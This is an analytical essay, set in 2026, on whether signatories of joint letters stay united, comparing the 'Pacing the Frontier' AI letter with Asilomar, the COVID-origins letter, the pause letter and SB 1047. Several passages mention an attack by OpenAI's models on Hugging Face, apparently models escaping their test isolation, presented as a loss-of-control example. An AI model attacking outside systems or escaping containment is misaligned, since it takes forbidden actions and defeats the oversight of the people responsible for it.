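In August, Senator Bernie Sanders used the letter to support a much stronger demand. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces what Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Sanders told them that top scientists at their own companies had called for "a safety mechanism—a pause button". He quoted the signatories' warning about losing control and demanded that the companies pause AI development now. He wrote that if they did not take appropriate action, he and his Senate colleagues would.

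Sanders gave the same reasons as the signatories, but they had asked a government to help develop tools, while he asked companies to stop. Zvi objects that this is "importantly not what the Pacing the Frontier letter calls for". Dean Ball, who signed the letter, explained that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than today's. Sanders's view of how serious the danger is comes closer to that of another signatory, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, though he calls his numbers very approximate.

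Promises from AI companies supported Sanders's demand better than the letter did. He quoted commitments that Anthropic made in 2023, and Meta and OpenAI in 2025, to pause or stop development under certain conditions. The companies can dispute whether those conditions now hold. The letter helped him by showing that people who build the technology share his worry.

President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), and CBS News quoted him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His remarks read more like an answer to Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, which asked the industry to slow down, than to the July letter. A president could refuse to slow AI and still pay for tools that would let a successor slow it, so his refusal does not strictly reject what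 the signatories asked for, although it makes his support seem unlikely.

Two agreements from that month come closer to the request:

- On 25 September the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).
- On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

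The dialogue is international, as the signatories wanted, but neither government announced that it would develop tools for pacing AI. The accord provides for audits, which any agreed slowdown would probably need so that rivals could check on each other. But it covers only American companies, and they can comply without slowing AI development. Gizmodo reported that Trump also named Jay Clayton on 4 October to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". If that body started working on ways to pace AI across several countries, that would be much better evidence for the signatories than either agreement.

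Chinese officials had their own reasons for talking to the United States. On 14 September, White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson had accused US organisations of "fearmongering" in response to Amodei's essay. Yet the head of China's Ministry of State Security was warning that AI could threaten the Communist Party through cyberattacks and biased information. Less than two weeks later, the two governments had agreed to talk. They still differed over what to call the talks, which Beijing's statement refers to as a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

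### The Hugging Face incident as a rival explanation

The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face became public in mid-July, less than two weeks before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared. Any rise in official attention after the letter also came after the attack, so comparing the months before and after can't alone separate their effects.

The attack was already having effects when the letter came out on 28 July. The day before, Nvidia announced a coalition with Adobe, CrowdStrike and others to develop tools for AI safety and cybersecurity, which The Business Times connects with the attack. Sanders described the attack to the company heads before he mentioned their scientists. Amodei had signed the July letter, but in September he said that the attack and the industry's progress towards self-improving AI had convinced him that pacing was necessary.

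In September, officials agreed to a channel for incidents and an accord on internal controls. The attack explains these measures better than the letter does. After an attack, we would expect officials to turn to security, oversight of companies and emergency communication. If the letter had driven events, we would expect some sign of its unusual request, an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI research.

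The letter may still have affected how people understood the attack. Because more than a thousand industry employees were warning about loss of control, a senator could present the break-in as an example of what they feared. Without the letter, OpenAI could have presented it as an ordinary security failure, to be fixed by isolating its tests better. The senator would probably have written to the companies anyway, but with less authority.

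The July letter could also have influenced the accord indirectly, by making it easier for Amodei to publish his proposal that companies let independent evaluators work inside them. Seventeen days after he made that proposal, his company signed the accord, which provides for an external auditor. He doesn't credit the letter with this effect. Other possible influences include Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the approaching midterm elections.

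White reports that in Britain, King Charles was expected to bring AI executives and members of the government together to discuss AI's risks. Amodei's essay probably did not prompt the meeting, because news of it appeared only a day after the essay and organisers can hardly have arranged it overnight. The July letter and the attack both came early enough to have prompted it. An invitation or briefing paper from August might show which of them the organisers had in mind.

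### What vague wording lets officials do

Critics of vague statements can point to officials who endorsed one without committing much money to the problem. Sunak said the £100 million for his taskforce was more than any other country had spent on AI safety. In the same speech, he promised nearly £1 billion for a supercomputer. A signatory of the extinction statement could complain that governments don't treat a risk comparable to nuclear war this way, but the sentence she signed contains no spending figure to hold him to.

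The case for vague wording is that it lets a politician act without first losing an argument with his own party. Sunak led a government that opposed new AI laws. If the signatories had demanded a licensing law, he would have had to reject the demand or avoid the subject. Because they had not, he could quote them in full and set up a public body to test the companies' models. The twelve European legislators also used their loose summary of the pause letter as the basis for promising specific rules.

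The pause letter made the most definite demand of any of these statements, but UNESCO, the White House and the European legislators wanted something else and dropped it. Its precise wording did make the omission easy to see, because nobody could claim that the laboratories had paused, while any government can say that it gives AI high priority.

Vague wording is most useful when an official already wants to act and needs support, and least useful when the official would rather do nothing. Critics and defenders could settle particular cases by checking whether the official went on to do anything difficult or expensive that was not already planned. Sunak's institute does fairly well on this test. It hired staff and tested models, and the expert panel he proposed led to the International AI Safety Report.

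However, the institute depended on companies to give it access voluntarily. In September 2026 White reported that Anthropic had decided not to submit its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, for testing. Anthropic's chief executive had signed the extinction statement, but its signatories had not asked for compulsory tests, so the decision did not break any promise in it.

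## Do signatories stay together after the statement is published?

Most joint statements leave some later decisions open, and signatories then have to rely on their own reasons to make them. Biologists faced such decisions long before AI researchers did, and two of their letters had very different outcomes.

### The Berg letter and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and they called the result recombinant DNA. They usually copied it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and some feared that an altered strain might escape and spread. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to join them in postponing two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would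 link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

The eleven signatories worked in this field, so they were giving up some of their own experiments. They admitted they had little data on the danger and that the halt might end some worthwhile research. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the field, to set up an advisory committee. They called for an international meeting early the next year, so anyone who disliked the halt knew roughly when people would reconsider it.

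Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent out a 16-page memorandum endorsing the letter's aims "but not necessarily the scope", but he still stopped his own experiments of the first type.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Fredrickson (1991), *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, a history by a former director of the NIH, lists all eleven signatories as participants. On the second day James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the halt without the strict categories that one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had changed in six months.

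Andrew Lewis, a virologist, dissented in the other direction. His working group wanted to let most experiments with animal viruses resume under existing safety rules, so he wrote a one-page minority report asking researchers to wait for safer carriers for the DNA. A day later the group produced a new, unanimous report that moved towards his view.

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, led a session on biological containment, which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. People who had mostly argued about whether an experiment was safe enough to do could now also discuss how to make it safer.

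On the third evening a panel of lawyers warned the scientists about liability and government regulation, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might get the final say over their work. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite. So some of them probably supported the final statement partly to keep outsiders from writing the rules, a reason unrelated to the danger of the experiments.

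The organisers wrote the statement overnight, and at noon the next day only four or five people voted against it. At least two of them, Watson and Stanley Cohen, were among the eleven who had signed the letter. Watson wanted fewer restrictions, while Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording.

The final version, published by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, replaced the halt with a scale:

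| Level | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low risk | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols | Copying DNA from cold-blooded animals, using the safest carriers available |
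| Moderate risk | Gloves, lower air pressure than outside, weakened bacteria and carriers | Copying DNA from mammals or most animal viruses |
| High risk | Air locks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened organisms | Experiments whose products could cause severe disease or ecological damage |
| Postponed | No experiments for now | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes |

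The two types of experiment in the 1974 letter later came under different restrictions. Researchers could resume most work on animal viruses with moderate precautions. They needed moderate or high precautions to make dangerous bacteria resistant to more antibiotics, and they still could not copy toxin genes.

The participants did not have to agree on how dangerous the work was. The organisers wrote that people's assessments of the risks might differ, but that few thought the method free of risk. They proposed that precautions should match the estimated risk and that scientists should revise both as they learned more. A biologist who thought mammalian DNA was harmless and one who feared it could both accept this rule and keep arguing about which precautions it required. The rule is what Sunstein calls a low-level principle. It had a practical advantage over a ban because someone who lost an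 argument about an experiment could still do the experiment in a better-equipped laboratory.

The new NIH committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. From then on the rules did not depend on continued agreement, because even an American scientist who had voted against the statement had to follow it to keep a grant. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* records that the biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought the NIH should not regulate research that it also funded. His objection was reasonable, but the NIH could easily enforce the rules because it funded the research.

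The organisers kept the meeting together partly by limiting its agenda. They asked speakers to say little about the benefits of the research. An open letter from Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, asked for public participation and a longer halt, but the conference never formally discussed it. Berg (2004), in an essay also called *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, lists other subjects that critics wanted discussed, including biological weapons, gene therapy, genetic screening and the environmental effects of modified crops. He replies that these were still far off, while scientists were already planning the experiments that the meeting did discuss.

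That was a sensible reason to leave out gene therapy but a less convincing one for weapons, because a hostile government could have planned experiments too. In any case, those subjects would have divided the participants differently. Two biologists who agree on how likely a bacterium is to escape may still disagree about whether parents should choose their children's genes, and no laboratory result would settle that disagreement.

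Public controversy broke out anyway, in American towns and in Congress. According to the magazine Distillations, Berg told a television interviewer in March 1977 that the halt had been right at the time but that he did not know what he would decide now. The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. By Berg's account, scientists have since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments with no documented harm to public health. The dissenters who thought the danger was exaggerated were therefore largely right about the biology, although nobody at Asilomar had the evidence to show it.

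### Eighteen scientists and the origins of COVID-19

In May 2021 eighteen scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Investigate the origins of COVID-19* (Bloom, Chan and colleagues, 2021), arguing that neither a natural origin of the virus nor a laboratory accident could yet be ruled out and asking for a proper investigation of both. Zimmer and Gorman (2021) reported in the New York Times that a World Health Organization team had called a laboratory leak extremely unlikely after visiting the Wuhan Institute of Virology without investigating it.

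The signatories had different expectations. Sarah Cobey, an epidemiologist in Chicago, thought an animal origin more likely but feared that failing to investigate a possible accident would set a precedent. Alina Chan, a molecular biologist in Boston, had been pressing scientists since 2020 to take a laboratory origin seriously. They could sign together because both wanted the same evidence, whichever answer it supported. The biologist Kristian Andersen, who did not sign, objected that the letter created a "false equivalence" between the two explanations.

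Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist in Arizona, signed the letter and then looked for evidence himself. In November 2021 he argued in *Science* that the supposed first patient, an accountant, had fallen ill about eight days later than the official report stated. That made a seafood seller at Wuhan's Huanan market the earliest known case. In July 2022 he and colleagues mapped the homes of 155 people who had caught the disease in December 2019. The homes clustered around the market, even those of patients with no known link to it. The team, which included Kristian Andersen, concluded that the market was the early centre of the pandemic.

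Chan reached the opposite conclusion. She wrote a book about the search for the virus's origins with the science writer Matt Ridley, and in 2024 argued in the New York Times that the pandemic had probably started in a laboratory. Within three years, two signatories had publicly taken opposite sides on the question the letter left open.

Neither of them had to withdraw their signature over this split, because the letter asked for an investigation, and someone who believes she knows the answer can still want the records opened. Worobey's papers were the sort of work the letter had called for, though he lacked the hospital and laboratory records that would have helped most. Critics of his map reply that doctors may have found more cases near the market because they looked there first. Fuller records could show how far that is true.

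The letter's signatories had less control over how other people used their work. In October 2021, the Los Angeles Times' *When will the Wall Street Journal stop publishing lab-leak propaganda?* quoted Jesse Bloom, the letter's first author, on a paper he had co-written. Others had cited the paper to support the lab-leak theory, but Bloom said its finding did not shed meaningful light on the virus's origins either way.

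A rival letter had a steadier list of signatories. In February 2020, 27 scientists wrote in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, to condemn the idea of a laboratory origin as a conspiracy theory. In July 2021, 24 of them signed a new statement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Daszak and scientists stand by Lancet letter condemning Wuhan lab ‘conspiracy theories’* (2021). They again declared solidarity with their Chinese colleagues but softened their claims about the virus's origins. The group kept most of its members by changing the text, so a stable list doesn't show that the signatories' first conclusion held up.

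### Musk and the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent for the pause letter. But the signatories of Berg's letter promised to stop their own experiments, while most of the pause letter's signatories were asking others to stop, since very few of them could have trained a system more powerful than GPT-4.

Elon Musk was one of the few with the money to build advanced AI. He had registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada about two weeks before the date on the letter, and he announced it in July 2023. He said then that he would pause advanced AI development if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so xAI would build its own.

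Musk does not seem to have broken the literal terms of the six-month pause. xAI released its first chatbot, Grok, in November 2023, after the six months had passed, and ranked the underlying model below GPT-4. But the signatories had also warned of laboratories racing to build ever stronger systems, and in 2024 xAI built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 chips to train such systems. Another signatory, Emad Mostaque, ran Stability AI, which released language models in April 2023, but they were far too small to fall under the pause.

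Someone can sincerely want everyone to pause and still refuse to pause alone. The following table gives the value to a company of each combination of choices, before subtracting any danger that its managers see in continuing their own work:

| | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| The company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| The company continues | 4 | 2 |

If the managers put that danger below 1, they continue whatever the rival does, because 4 minus the danger is more than 3, and 2 minus the danger is more than 0. If they put it between 1 and 2, they pause only if the rival does. If they put it above 2, they pause in either case. All three kinds of manager would rather see both companies pause than both continue, so all three could sign a letter asking for a general pause. But if a rival ignores the letter, only the managers who put the danger above 2 will pause.

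Musk's explanation fits the second kind of manager, but the first kind could give the same explanation. We can't tell which kind he is because xAI's rivals never stopped, so we never saw what xAI would do once they had.

In an August 2026 post that Zvi quotes, the researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that AI had become dangerous enough for a laboratory to stop unilaterally, and that this would make it easier for others to follow. Zvi did not yet agree, though he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

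### The extinction statement and SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow a safety plan and to keep the ability to shut the model down. The state could have sued developers who neglected these duties if a catastrophe followed. It was the first major U.S. bill written with such catastrophes in mind, and it came a year after the extinction statement was signed.

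| Signatory of the extinction statement | Position on the bill |
|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell | Supported it |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | Supported it; the Center's lobbying arm co-sponsored it |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Asked for changes; after some of them, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | His company opposed it and wanted federal rules instead |
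| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Google, the parent company, opposed it |

The last two positions are the companies', and Hassabis may not have decided Google's. Some employees disagreed with their employers. In September more than a hundred current and former staff of leading AI companies asked the governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign the bill. Musk also supported it, although it would have applied to xAI. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, partly because it covered only the most expensive models and did not consider how they were used.

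Nobody in the table contradicted the extinction statement, which does not specify who should make the rules. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models and that a state law might drive engineers and companies out of California. Someone who fears extinction can also believe this. But Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so in practice the choice in 2024 was between the California bill and no law at all.

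Cost explains part of the pattern, since the bill would have cost the companies money, while the professors had no models for it to regulate. But cost doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI, which faced much the same duties, took different sides. Anthropic may have given more weight to the danger, or it may have expected a reputation for caution to help its business. The heads of both companies had signed the same sentence, and readers could not have predicted this difference from it.

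### After "Pacing the Frontier"

"Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools without describing them, and within weeks people were proposing some. Zvi reports that the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, set out several options. One would require companies to make a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe, before going further. Another would reserve a minimum share of computing power for safety work. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond preferred an industry consortium, which the government would exempt from some competition law so that its members could agree on delays and pay for independent tests.

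Hammond's consortium could begin quickly, but it would divide the signatories. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed while firmly opposing rules that established companies shape in their own favour, and an agreement among such companies on when to slow down is an obvious example. He would object less to a safety case if an independent body judged it, but people who expect very fast progress might reply that no such body could be ready in time.

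Signatories also differ on how much effort will be needed. Dean Ball expects things to go extraordinarily well if people show "even moderate prudence". Drake Thomas of Anthropic wants to use any extra time for much better ways of seeing inside AI systems, a well-funded industry of outside auditors and stronger defences against engineered diseases. Ball might support each of these, but if the first few succeeded, he would presumably want to speed up again long before Thomas.

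Some people inside the companies thought their employers were making the race worse. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in early September, said its belief that it was the only responsible laboratory had led it to race to build superintelligence first (Chivers 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). If he is right, a sincere fear of AI can make a company speed up, because its managers think the danger is greater if someone else wins.

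Three days after that report, Amodei published his essay. He wanted companies to let in independent evaluators, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed on its own to letting evaluators in. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would let evaluators in too. So the two rivals quickly agreed on the one step that each could take without waiting for the other, and that would place about the same burden on both.

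Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic continued to release models. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after Altman made clear in August that he still meant to release it soon. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. But OpenAI also paused some of its training that summer and autumn, and at the end of September the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved the next version of Astra over safety concerns.

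Releases are a poor test of whether a company means what it signed. As Zvi points out, releasing a model that already exists is different from developing a more capable one, and "Pacing the Frontier" had not asked companies to stop doing either. OpenAI's pauses are not much better evidence of cooperation, because they followed problems with its own systems that gave it reason to pause even without a letter. Stronger evidence would be a company delaying a training run it considered safe because its rivals had agreed to delay theirs. By early October 2026, neither company had announced such a delay.

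### What makes a coalition last?

Four things might help signatories stay together: a definite demand, a body that decides what happens next, compatible reasons and a low cost to each party. The cases compare as follows:

| Letter | Definite demand? | Body to decide the next step? | Compatible reasons? | Cost to signatories | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg letter | Yes | Yes, a conference and then the NIH | Mostly | High, for some months | Halt observed; at least two of eleven voted against the new rules |
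| COVID-19 origins letter | Partly | No | Yes | Low | Opposite conclusions, same request |
| Pause letter | Yes | No | Often not | None for most, very high for a few | No pause; Musk built a rival company |
| Extinction statement | No | No | Often not | None | Opposite sides on SB 1047 |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Partly | Only if the US government creates one | Often not | Low so far | Agreement on evaluators, none yet on a slower pace |

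The weakest of the four explanations is that signatories stay together when they have little to give up. Berg's signatories gave up the most and kept their promise, whereas the extinction statement's signatories gave up nothing and were on opposite sides within sixteen months. Agreement may even last longer when signing requires a sacrifice, because people who don't mean it are less likely to sign. Berg believes the public trusted the scientists because they were acting against their own interests. It matters more how much signatories must give up in the next step, and whether their rivals will give it up too. At Asilomar, a biologist in Boston lost about as much time as her competitor in California.

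A definite demand isn't enough either. Because the pause letter made one, it was easy to see that nobody had paused, but the letter gave no one a reason to pause first.

The best-supported way to keep signatories together is to have a body that decides the next step. The Asilomar participants disagreed until the last hour, but the rules still held because a committee adopted them and a funding agency could enforce them. Setting a date for the conference also mattered, because a signatory who disliked the halt only had to wait a few months for a chance to argue against it. That is much easier than defying colleagues or giving up the work for good.

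The biologists at Asilomar had compatible reasons because they disagreed mainly about facts, so experiments could eventually bring them to agreement and the NIH could relax its rules without betraying anyone. Berg doubts that the same method would work for disputes such as the one over research on human embryos, where people hold irreconcilable ethical or religious views and often have money at stake. He also notes that the scientists settled the matter before a determined opposition had formed. AI already has commercial rivals and organised opponents, so an Asilomar for AI would start with most of the disadvantages he describes.

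Five famous letters are too few to show which condition matters most, and the Berg letter had nearly all the favourable conditions at once. Its field was also small enough for a meeting of 150 people to represent most of its leading laboratories. A useful test would be a letter with a strong deciding body and signatories whose values conflict. If they stayed together, organisers could worry less about why people sign and more about who takes over after publication.

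### Does it matter if signatories part company?

Some people think a letter has served its purpose once people have read it. Chan took this view of the COVID-19 letter. Within two weeks of its publication, President Biden had ordered his intelligence agencies to investigate the virus's origins. Chan told MIT Technology Review (2021), "I just wanted people to investigate, take it seriously. My job is done."

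Stanford Magazine's *Germ Theories* (2021) also credits the letter with prompting a statement from the president, calls for a congressional inquiry and hundreds, possibly thousands, of articles. This may overstate the letter's effect, because David Relman, who led the effort, is a Stanford professor, and other news about the Wuhan laboratory came out the same month. Still, the letter plausibly made the question respectable, and neither Worobey's later papers nor Chan's book could undo that.

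But her job was done only if the aim was to get attention. The letter asked for an investigation with access to the records of laboratories and health agencies. The American intelligence agencies did not have that access in China, and in August 2021 they reported that they could not agree on an answer. If the eighteen had kept pressing for those records together, they might still have failed, but nobody could have replied that the scientists were divided.

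Whether a later split is a failure depends on who has to act. If a government can grant the request with one decision, as Truman could have with Szilard's petition, the signatories can quarrel afterwards without harming their cause. The Berg letter asked its signatories and their colleagues to hold off on experiments for months, so it would have failed if the signatories had resumed theirs in August 1974. The pause letter asked a few companies to hold back in the same way, so Musk's new company mattered more than Marcus's criticisms of the text.

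"Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government to act first, and by signing, its individual signatories have already done most of what they can. Anthropic and OpenAI, which endorsed it as companies, can still affect the outcome because any tools for pacing AI would have to work on them. If either company later opposed the tools, the government would find it much harder to build them, even with a thousand signatures from employees.
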